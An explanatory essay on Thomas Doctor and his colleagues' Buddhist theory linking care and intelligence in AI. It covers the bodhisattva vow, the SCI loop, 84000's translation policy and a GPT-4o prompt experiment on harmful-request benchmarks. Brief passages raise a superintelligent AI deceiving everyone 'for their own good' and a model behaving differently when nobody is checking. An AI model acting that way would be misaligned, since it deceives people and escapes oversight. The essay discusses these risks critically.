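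When the group introduced the two cones, they wrote that goals cease to exist if the care cone shrinks to a point or extends over every possible state. For example, a thermostat set to allow every temperature has nothing to do. But the vow gives the bodhisattva a care cone without limits, and they conclude that the bodhisattva has infinite goals. Separating caring about every being from wanting every state probably resolves this difficulty in the diagram. A physician can care about all the patients in a hospital and still want only the outcomes in which they recover.

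### Agent, act and object

Doctor and colleagues used the ideas of no-self and emptiness to explain why anyone would keep a vow. They argued that when someone knows something, the knower, the knowing and what is known are neither separate nor identical.

A woman who recognises a friend at a station is a recogniser only because she is recognising someone, and there is no recognition without her and the friend. So the woman, the friend and the recognition aren't separate. They aren't identical either, because then she would be the friend she recognises. The group concluded that all three are constructs, with the same status as dreams and mirages, and applied this even to the insight and the person who has it.

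Nāgārjuna argued in the same way about desire and the person who desires. Doctor probably wrote these passages, or at least shaped them, since he was the only specialist in Buddhist philosophy among the five authors and had spent years translating arguments of this kind. The paper's references also include *The Application of Mindfulness of the Sacred Dharma*, the very long sūtra he translated for 84000.

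The insight is supposed to change how a bodhisattva treats people. Afterwards the world of separate selves reappears, but the bodhisattva's own self no longer seems to need special attention. The bodhisattva now feels that "this one deserves to flourish" about everyone, as strongly as people ordinarily feel it about themselves.

The group reported this as traditional teaching. As an argument, it faces the same objection as Śāntideva's: losing the sense of self might leave someone caring about no one. The group did suggest a mechanism, in which agents model other selves with the same machinery they use to model their own. A system that already works to reduce its own stress would then only need to turn its sensors outwards. But people can notice someone's stress without wanting to relieve it, as con artists do.

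The group also made a related argument for why vows are useful. To control their thoughts perfectly, people would have to know each thought before having it, which means they would already have thought it. Otherwise each thought would need an earlier act of control, which would need another, without end. The group concluded that nobody controls their next thought, but that over the years people can change the kinds of thoughts they tend to have, and that a vow is a way of doing so. This is sensible advice, but the argument only rules out perfect control. A pianist, for example, controls the playing without planning every finger movement in advance.

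### Does caring more make an agent more capable?

The paper contains no experiment, so its argument depends heavily on its definitions. If intelligence is the capacity to identify and relieve stress, an agent that takes on other beings' stress has given itself a bigger task. But that doesn't necessarily make it better at the task, just as a first-year medical student doesn't learn any medicine by vowing to cure every disease.

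Doctor and colleagues could answer by pointing to a passage where they describe care as practical concern, meaning that the agent is "willing and able" to spend energy on monitoring and controlling something. In that sense, more care does involve more ability. But their argument also depends on a second sense of care. A new bodhisattva's care isn't infinite in the first sense, because no human can monitor creatures in distant galaxies. The vow makes care infinite only if care includes wishing for things that are out of reach, and wishing doesn't take much intelligence.

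A weaker version of the claim is much more plausible. The vow may lead the medical student to study harder and so be a better doctor ten years later. The group described a cycle like this, in which wider care brings harder problems, these call for more intelligence, and greater intelligence reveals further problems. They admitted that the cycle can break down and that it never leads to a state of rest. For them this is the point of taking the vow joyfully, since a bodhisattva accepts from the start that the work won't end. CSAS later developed the idea into its SCI loop.

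Somebody could test the weaker version. On the Be Here Now Network podcast *Walking Each Other Home with Mirabai Bush*, Duane talked about filling simulated "toy universes" with AI agents, including bodhisattva agents that could keep expanding their care, and watching how they developed. He hoped that an agent with a wider circle of care would look for solutions that benefited the whole group. That would be worth knowing, though an agent could choose better goals without being better at achieving them. The 2022 paper reports no such simulation.

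The group also argued that care has to come before knowledge. They thought an agent that vowed only to know everything would have no explicit drive to change anything and might become passive. But they underrated curiosity, since a chemist who just wants to know what a compound does still has to heat it, mix it with other things and build the equipment.

### The tyrant and Māra

If wider care means greater intelligence, a villain with universal ambitions ought to be as intelligent as a bodhisattva. Doctor and his colleagues considered two villains in response to this problem.

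The first vows to subjugate everyone throughout time and space for personal pleasure. The group answered that such a person's wants are limited and predictable, because people mostly want the same few things, such as pleasure, wealth and health, while a bodhisattva has to learn the different needs of infinitely many beings.

They are right about the goals but wrong about the work needed to achieve them. Most people won't submit willingly, so the tyrant has to predict what each of them will do and prevent it. Winning at chess is a simple goal too, and people have spent centuries getting better at it. The mistake is serious when applied to AI, because a standard fear in AI safety is a very capable system with a trivial goal.

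Māra, the harder case, is a kind of devil in Buddhist scripture who tried to distract the Buddha on the eve of his awakening, and sometimes a general principle of evil. The group imagined him vowing to prevent awakening wherever there are beings, which makes his concern as universal as a bodhisattva's and just as focused on others. But they tentatively argued that Māra only wants to preserve the status quo, in which beings suffer, and that this would take far less measuring and changing than endless transformation does.

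This reply fails because the paper's own basic example of intelligence is an agent that holds something steady despite disturbances, as a body does with its temperature. Māra also has opponents. If bodhisattvas keep inventing new ways to help beings awaken, Māra has to understand each one well enough to block it, because a being needs only one to escape.

The best defence of the reply is that awakening is very difficult, so Māra can leave most beings alone. The group suggested something similar when they compared Māra to entropy, inertia, Gödel's limits on mathematical proof and the finite speed of light, which hold everyone back all the time. But on this defence, Māra needs little intelligence because his task happens to be easy, not because he lacks compassion.

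The reply also doesn't address a more inventive villain, a being that vows to devise new torments forever, each fitted to its victim. This being is committed to endless transformation and has to know every creature's weaknesses in detail. The group could say that it isn't intelligent because it causes stress instead of relieving it. That would win the argument by definition, and even the definition doesn't clearly exclude the tormentor, because it is relieving its own stress, the gap between the world as it is and the world it wants. The care light cone can't distinguish kindness from cruelty, though it can show how far an agent's concern extends.

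### What the group wanted from AI

Doctor and colleagues nevertheless proposed that engineers should create only beings with a large capacity for compassion towards others. They also proposed that what people owe a being should depend on how much care it can show, or could come to show, for those around it, rather than on whether it is made of cells or silicon.

The second proposal has the advantage that a person wouldn't lose moral standing by getting an artificial kidney, or even an artificial brain that worked as well as the old one. But it wrongly excludes creatures that can suffer and don't care for others. A tortoise, for example, leaves its eggs after burying them, yet hurting it is still wrong, and the bodhisattva vow covers it too.

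Others in the group hoped that AI could avoid some human mistakes about the self. Solomonova wondered on the Be Here Now Network podcast what it would be like to design a being that never had to unlearn individualism. In their 2023 article about the project, Doctor and Linkenhoker similarly suggested developing intelligence without a single, enduring centre. They claimed that efforts to improve AI and align it with human objectives largely aimed to give it a sense of self. This is a poor description of alignment research at the time, which was mostly about getting models to follow instructions and avoid harm.

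The 2022 paper's account of AI has dated quickly. It presents deep learning mainly as training on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat", although large language models already learned mostly by predicting unlabelled text. The group thought the kind of growth that might lead to artificial general intelligence would require a radical expansion of goals, organised around relieving stress. Developers have since made AI far more general and capable without that expansion, largely by training bigger models with more computing power and rewarding them for solving problems. This progress is strong evidence against the idea that AI has to care about others to become intelligent. It also makes the group's other proposal, that people should build only AI that does care, more urgent than it was in 2022.

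## 2023 to 2026: technology, superintelligence and the Buddhist canon

In 2023 CSAS turned the cycle of care and intelligence from its 2022 paper into a general model of agents. *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (*BioSystems*, 2023) introduced the model as the stress-care-intelligence feedback loop, or SCI loop. The group used it to argue that technology is a partner to people rather than a mere tool.

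### The SCI loop

"Autopoietic" means self-making. A living cell makes its own membrane and the molecules that keep it going, and the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela thought this was what made it alive. CSAS wanted a model that would also cover machines and mixtures of machine and living parts.

The loop begins with stress, a mismatch an agent perceives between how things are and how they should be. Care is the agent's concern to relieve the mismatch, and relieving it effectively takes intelligence. The agent's action changes the situation, new mismatches appear, and the loop starts again. For example, a gardener who sees his beans wilting wants to save them, so he waters them. The wet soil then attracts slugs, and he has to learn how to deal with them.

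The 2022 paper had defined stress as the gap itself, whether or not anyone noticed it. Someone with undetected high blood pressure is under stress by that definition but not by the new one. The change suits the loop, since nobody acts on a problem they haven't noticed. But it makes the model harder to apply to bacteria and software, because doing so now requires explaining what it means for them to perceive a mismatch.

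People and machines join up through what the group called stress-transfers. In a simple case, a driver at home needs to be at the airport by six. When the driver types the destination into a navigation app, the app gets its own mismatch, between where the car is and where it should be, and picks a route. Then the driver misses a turn while talking to a passenger. The app detects the error first and tells the driver to make a U-turn, which gives the driver a problem that started in the app. The driver turns round, and the mismatch shrinks for both of them.

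CSAS held that an SCI loop is an individual only because of what it does, and that it has no permanent essence. The driver and the app can therefore count as one larger loop while they keep passing stress back and forth. The group concluded that "integration and mutual respect" should be the default between people and technology.

The example of the airport trip supports the case for integration better than the case for respect. The driver could miss a flight, but the app loses nothing if the trip goes wrong, and it has a destination only because somebody entered one. A partner normally has something at stake. Some AI systems may one day have something at stake too, but the SCI loop can't be used to identify them, because it describes the driver and the app in the same terms.

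The group also thought the loop revealed an intrinsic link between facts and ethics, since every intelligent agent responds to a difference between what is and what should be. But it takes a separate argument to show which agents' standards are worth meeting. A computer virus that spreads whenever it finds an uninfected machine also responds to such a difference, and nobody has any reason to help it.

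### A second grant and a book for religious leaders

Doctor led a second Templeton project, grant 22085, from 28 July 2023 to 28 June 2024. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Human Flourishing through Models of Care and Intelligence*, the team wanted to help develop an AI agent with the characteristics of a bodhisattva. It planned to bring AI researchers together with Buddhist scholars and teachers, hold a final meeting in the Himalayas, and produce a book or special journal issue. It also planned to use storytelling to present the ideas to the tech sector and the public.

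The team argued that AI can't emulate human intelligence without the capacity to care. This argument is open to the same objections as the 2022 paper. CSAS doesn't seem to have published a bodhisattva agent or a simulation of one, so the "toy universes" Duane talked about apparently remain an idea.

The group produced a collection of essays, *Insights*, with Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche. The book grew out of a 2022 workshop in Nepal, held before the second grant began. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS), Announcement of First Publication* calls Doctor the principal, so the announcement dates from 2024 or later. "First publication" must mean the first under the centre's name, since its members had already published journal articles.

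Most of Doctor's work on AI presents Buddhist ideas to scientists, whereas *Insights* is written for a Buddhist audience. Its short essays, in English and Tibetan, explain recent scientific discoveries to religious leaders. The centre has invited scholars in fields from biology to religion to contribute more.

### "Building Bodhisattvas"

Doctor's 2024 Buddhistdoor essay *Building Bodhisattvas*, written ahead of a conference in Taipei that June, addressed one part of AI alignment, deciding what an AI system should pursue. He argued that aligning AI with human values assumes that humanity has a coherent set of them, and that history suggests otherwise. He wrote that people can be both immensely creative and utterly destructive, that their record of caring for one another is "inconsistent at best", and that even individuals struggle to say consistently what they want. He therefore proposed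 the bodhisattva as the model for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

In Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future of AI*, Peter Hershock, who wrote a book on Buddhism and intelligent technology, said that aligning AI with human interests is "the worst thing possible" from a Buddhist perspective. He pointed to Gaza, Ukraine, domestic violence and hunger.

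Human values do conflict, but an AI system doesn't always need a complete theory of what humanity wants. An assistant can book the train its user asked for and ask a question when the request is unclear. The bodhisattva ideal doesn't remove the conflicts. Suppose a landlord needs the rent to pay for a parent's care, and the tenant has just lost a job. Both are suffering, and wanting everyone to flourish doesn't settle who should bear the cost. Doctor wrote that a bodhisattva-like AGI wouldn't give ultimate priority to any being. That rules out favouritism, but the system would still have to choose between the landlord and the tenant.

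Doctor also claimed that the ideal transcends any particular religion. Compassion may, but a bodhisattva also tries to lead beings to awakening, which many people don't want. Buddhist scripture even allows some deception for this purpose. In a parable from the *Lotus Sūtra*, a father lures his children out of a burning house by promising them toy carts that aren't there. People readily forgive the father, but a superintelligent system that would mislead everyone for their own good is close to what AI safety researchers fear. Doctor named two key features of a bodhisattva-like AGI, universal compassion and "radical cognitive expansion", and honesty should be a third.

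Getting an AI system to adopt the ideal is a separate problem. According to *Why Buddhism and AI?*, the meditation teacher Jack Kornfield asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the bodhisattva vow could underlie AI when the two were on stage a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Altman joked that Kornfield could write ten pages on how everyone should live and the system would do that. But even if a model learned to recite the vow, its developers would still have to find out whether it follows the vow when nobody is checking.

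Doctor expects the vow to make AI more capable because of the SCI loop. In his essay, a system that seeks out stress grows more intelligent, one that only maintains the status quo stays the same, and one that avoids stress declines. This is partly plausible, since chess players improve by playing people who beat them. But a chess player may only want a higher rating, and selfish agents can seek out hard problems as eagerly as kind ones. Doctor also wrote that ignoring stress is a way of caring about it. If so, no agent could notice a problem without caring about it, which makes the theory very hard to test.

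Building such an AI could also be cruel to the machine. CSAS translates the Buddhist word for suffering as "stress", so an AI built to seek out everyone's stress sounds like one built to suffer without limit. Doctor and Linkenhoker themselves asked in 2023 whether it is morally defensible to develop an agent that can feel pain or loneliness.

Emptiness is supposed to help here. Doctor wrote that a system that understood emptiness could recognise every being's stress with genuine care and not be overwhelmed, because stress is linked to the mistaken perception of fixed identities. In a somewhat similar way, a good nurse can see that a patient's pain needs relief without being in pain. But the mismatch the nurse perceives isn't suffering, so "stress" again has two meanings. The essay also describes the bodhisattva's final goal as knowledge free of stress. If stress prompts care and intelligence,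 it is unclear what would sustain them in a fully awakened being.

### Selves as perspectives

SCI loops can split or merge, so Doctor's model doesn't need a permanent self. The preprint *Selves as Perspectives* develops this idea further. Its authorship and date are unconfirmed, so it may not be Doctor's work, but it shares CSAS's vocabulary of stress, universal care and bodhisattvas.

The preprint treats an agent as an active perspective and agents as differing only in the objects they perceive. Two copies of a program attending to the same page in the same way would then be a single perspective. In biology, by contrast, selves have to form before they can grow beyond themselves, as single cells did when they joined into bodies. The preprint's new suggestion is that AGI could bypass these cycles of forming and outgrowing a self at crucial points. A perspective can be shared and has no fixed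 boundary, so it could in principle respond to stress anywhere.

Objects alone probably can't distinguish one agent from another. A thief and an owner may be looking at the same bicycle, and a wider view wouldn't make the thief honest. If their objects differ because the thief sees loot and the owner sees a way to get to work, then each "object" already includes what the agent wants, and the theory hasn't explained where the wants came from.

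The preprint also proposes that agents perceive a "putative space of patterns", some of which are minds. A Madhyamaka philosopher would ask whether those patterns exist independently of anything else, because if they do, Nāgārjuna's arguments apply to them too.

### An experiment with prompts

In 2025, researchers outside CSAS, drawing partly on its 2022 paper, tested some Buddhist ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the model 100 potentially harmful requests from a safety benchmark called AILuminate. The baseline condition used only the requests. Five others added instructions based on emptiness, mindfulness, boundless care, non-duality (the absence of any deep division between self and other), or "prior relaxation", which meant that the model should question its own assumptions. A final condition combined all of these except prior relaxation. GPT-4o also scored the answers from 0 to 100.

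The average score was 59.4 for the bare requests, 71.6 with the boundless-care instructions and 74.7 with the combined instructions. The combined instructions' gain over the bare requests was nearly one standard deviation. The emptiness instructions alone scored 64.7, a gain that could be due to chance. In one request, a student who hadn't studied for a test asked for help cheating. The baseline answer was a one-line refusal, while the boundless-care answer suggested talking to the teacher and using the remaining hours well.

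That is a better answer, but it scored higher partly because the combined prompt told the model to show compassion and be honest about uncertainty, which earned marks. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the mark, and admitting uncertainty another 10%. The Buddhist content may not have mattered much. The prior-relaxation prompt had hardly any Buddhist language and mostly asked about biases, possible harms and the limits of the model's knowledge, but it produced about three-fifths of the full gain.

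The researchers also used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The prompts increased cooperation and joint rewards by more than seven standard deviations. Such a large difference suggests the model was simply following the prompts, some of which included instructions to avoid adversarial behaviour.

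None of this tests whether care drives intelligence. The researchers measured safety and cooperation, and a prompt can change how a model answers without changing what it can do. Testing that claim would require training two otherwise identical agents, one of them to care about a wider range of beings, and comparing them on problems unrelated to kindness.

### AI at 84000

Doctor became 84000's AI Strategic Consultant in 2025 or shortly before. RNS referred to him by that title in November 2025. 84000 introduced him as "new to this role" after 15 years of contributing to the project, which began in 2010.

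He told RNS that machine translation tools "can and do help achieve the best possible quality of the emerging translation". Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun who used to develop AI for Singapore's government, was impressed by the speed of AI translation but found its output poetic, persuasive and "not necessarily true".

84000's policy on these tools is quite restrictive, though RNS described the organisation as "leaning into" them. The policy doesn't allow AI to produce first drafts of canonical texts for publication, or to be the main basis for choosing between rival interpretations. Translators may use AI to compare editions, match Tibetan passages with English ones, and look for errors and omissions in human translations. They must record the prompts and the model, and qualified people must review everything. Doctor's remark about quality is consistent with these rules, since checking a human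 draft can improve it.

When 84000 wrote its policy, about 30% of the Kangyur, the collection of scriptures, and nearly all of the Tengyur, the even larger collection of treatises, still needed translating. With so much left to do, it is tempting to use AI more, but 84000 worried that AI's fluent English makes mistakes hard to spot, particularly for readers who don't know Tibetan, and that translators who leave the reading to AI will lose the skills they need to check its work. The concern about skills is stronger because it would remain even if the tools became very accurate.

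Its other main objection comes from Buddhist theory of knowledge. 84000 argued that a translation has to be justifiable by perception, reasoning or the testimony of a reliable person, and that an AI system is a "black box" that can't justify its output in any of these ways. Mabja's view that ordinary experience can support and correct an inference suggests a reply. Translators could test a tool on passages they already understand well. That would give them some reason to trust it without knowing how it works, though these tests would help least with rare words and doctrines, where 84000 expects the most mistakes.

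84000 has also tried to influence AI research. It held a workshop for AI researchers and Buddhist scholars in San Francisco on 26 and 27 July 2025. The "Dr. Doctor" in 84000's account of the workshop, *Bridging Buddhist Wisdom and AI Ethics*, is Andreas, and nothing in it indicates that Thomas attended. Max Song, an AI researcher and 84000 fellow, suggested that the translated canon could serve as data for guiding superintelligence towards human flourishing.

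Somebody would have to choose the passages carefully. The long sūtra that Thomas Doctor translated, for example, excuses a mother who beats her child to death. Human teachers have always explained, selected and sometimes played down parts of the canon. In 84000's May 2026 talk, *AI, Authenticity, and the Transmission of Buddhism*, Andreas Doctor was still discussing whether AI could take part in that kind of transmission.

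### A vow for superintelligence

In the same RNS interview, Thomas Doctor compared the pursuit of superintelligence to the Buddhist pursuit of awakening. He suggested that training AI on its own bodhisattva vow would provide a framework for thinking about superintelligence, because the vow is "intrinsically an altruistic pursuit" and people take it very seriously.

Chris Scammell, co-founder of the Buddhism & AI Initiative, told RNS he was unsure that building and enlightening a superintelligence "is the way we're going to build a better future". He preferred to help many people understand the problem and contribute. Scammell had been chief operating officer of Conjecture, an AI safety startup, before co-founding the initiative, which launched publicly in August 2025. He takes Buddhist ideas about AI seriously. *Emptiness and Emerging AI*, his report on a 2025 London symposium, asks whether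 they could make AI safer. He doubts the strategy, with good reason, because if developers can't tell whether a vow has worked until they have built a superintelligence, they will find out too late.

On 2 December 2026, the psychologist M. J. Crockett made a deeper objection in *What AI Can't Know*, arguing that compassion can't be programmed because ethical wisdom depends on bodies and relationships, and people pass it on "warm hand to warm hand". Crockett wrote that Altman had written to the Dalai Lama for advice on preventing ChatGPT from destroying humanity, and that Anthropic was consulting Buddhist scholars about training its model Claude. Crockett remarked that "you can't lie in the grass with a chatbot", after describing lying under aspen trees with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax's heart surgery.

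This may be right about how people learn compassion, but it doesn't show that machines can't reliably relieve suffering. A pacemaker keeps someone alive though it has no experience of a heartbeat. But Doctor can't rely entirely on that answer, because he wants AI that is "genuinely caring" as well as useful. His own education among visiting lamas also fits Crockett's account. 84000 holds that even a good translation of a sūtra needs a human teacher to bring it to life. If so, including a bodhisattva vow in a model's training data probably isn't enough to make the model caring.
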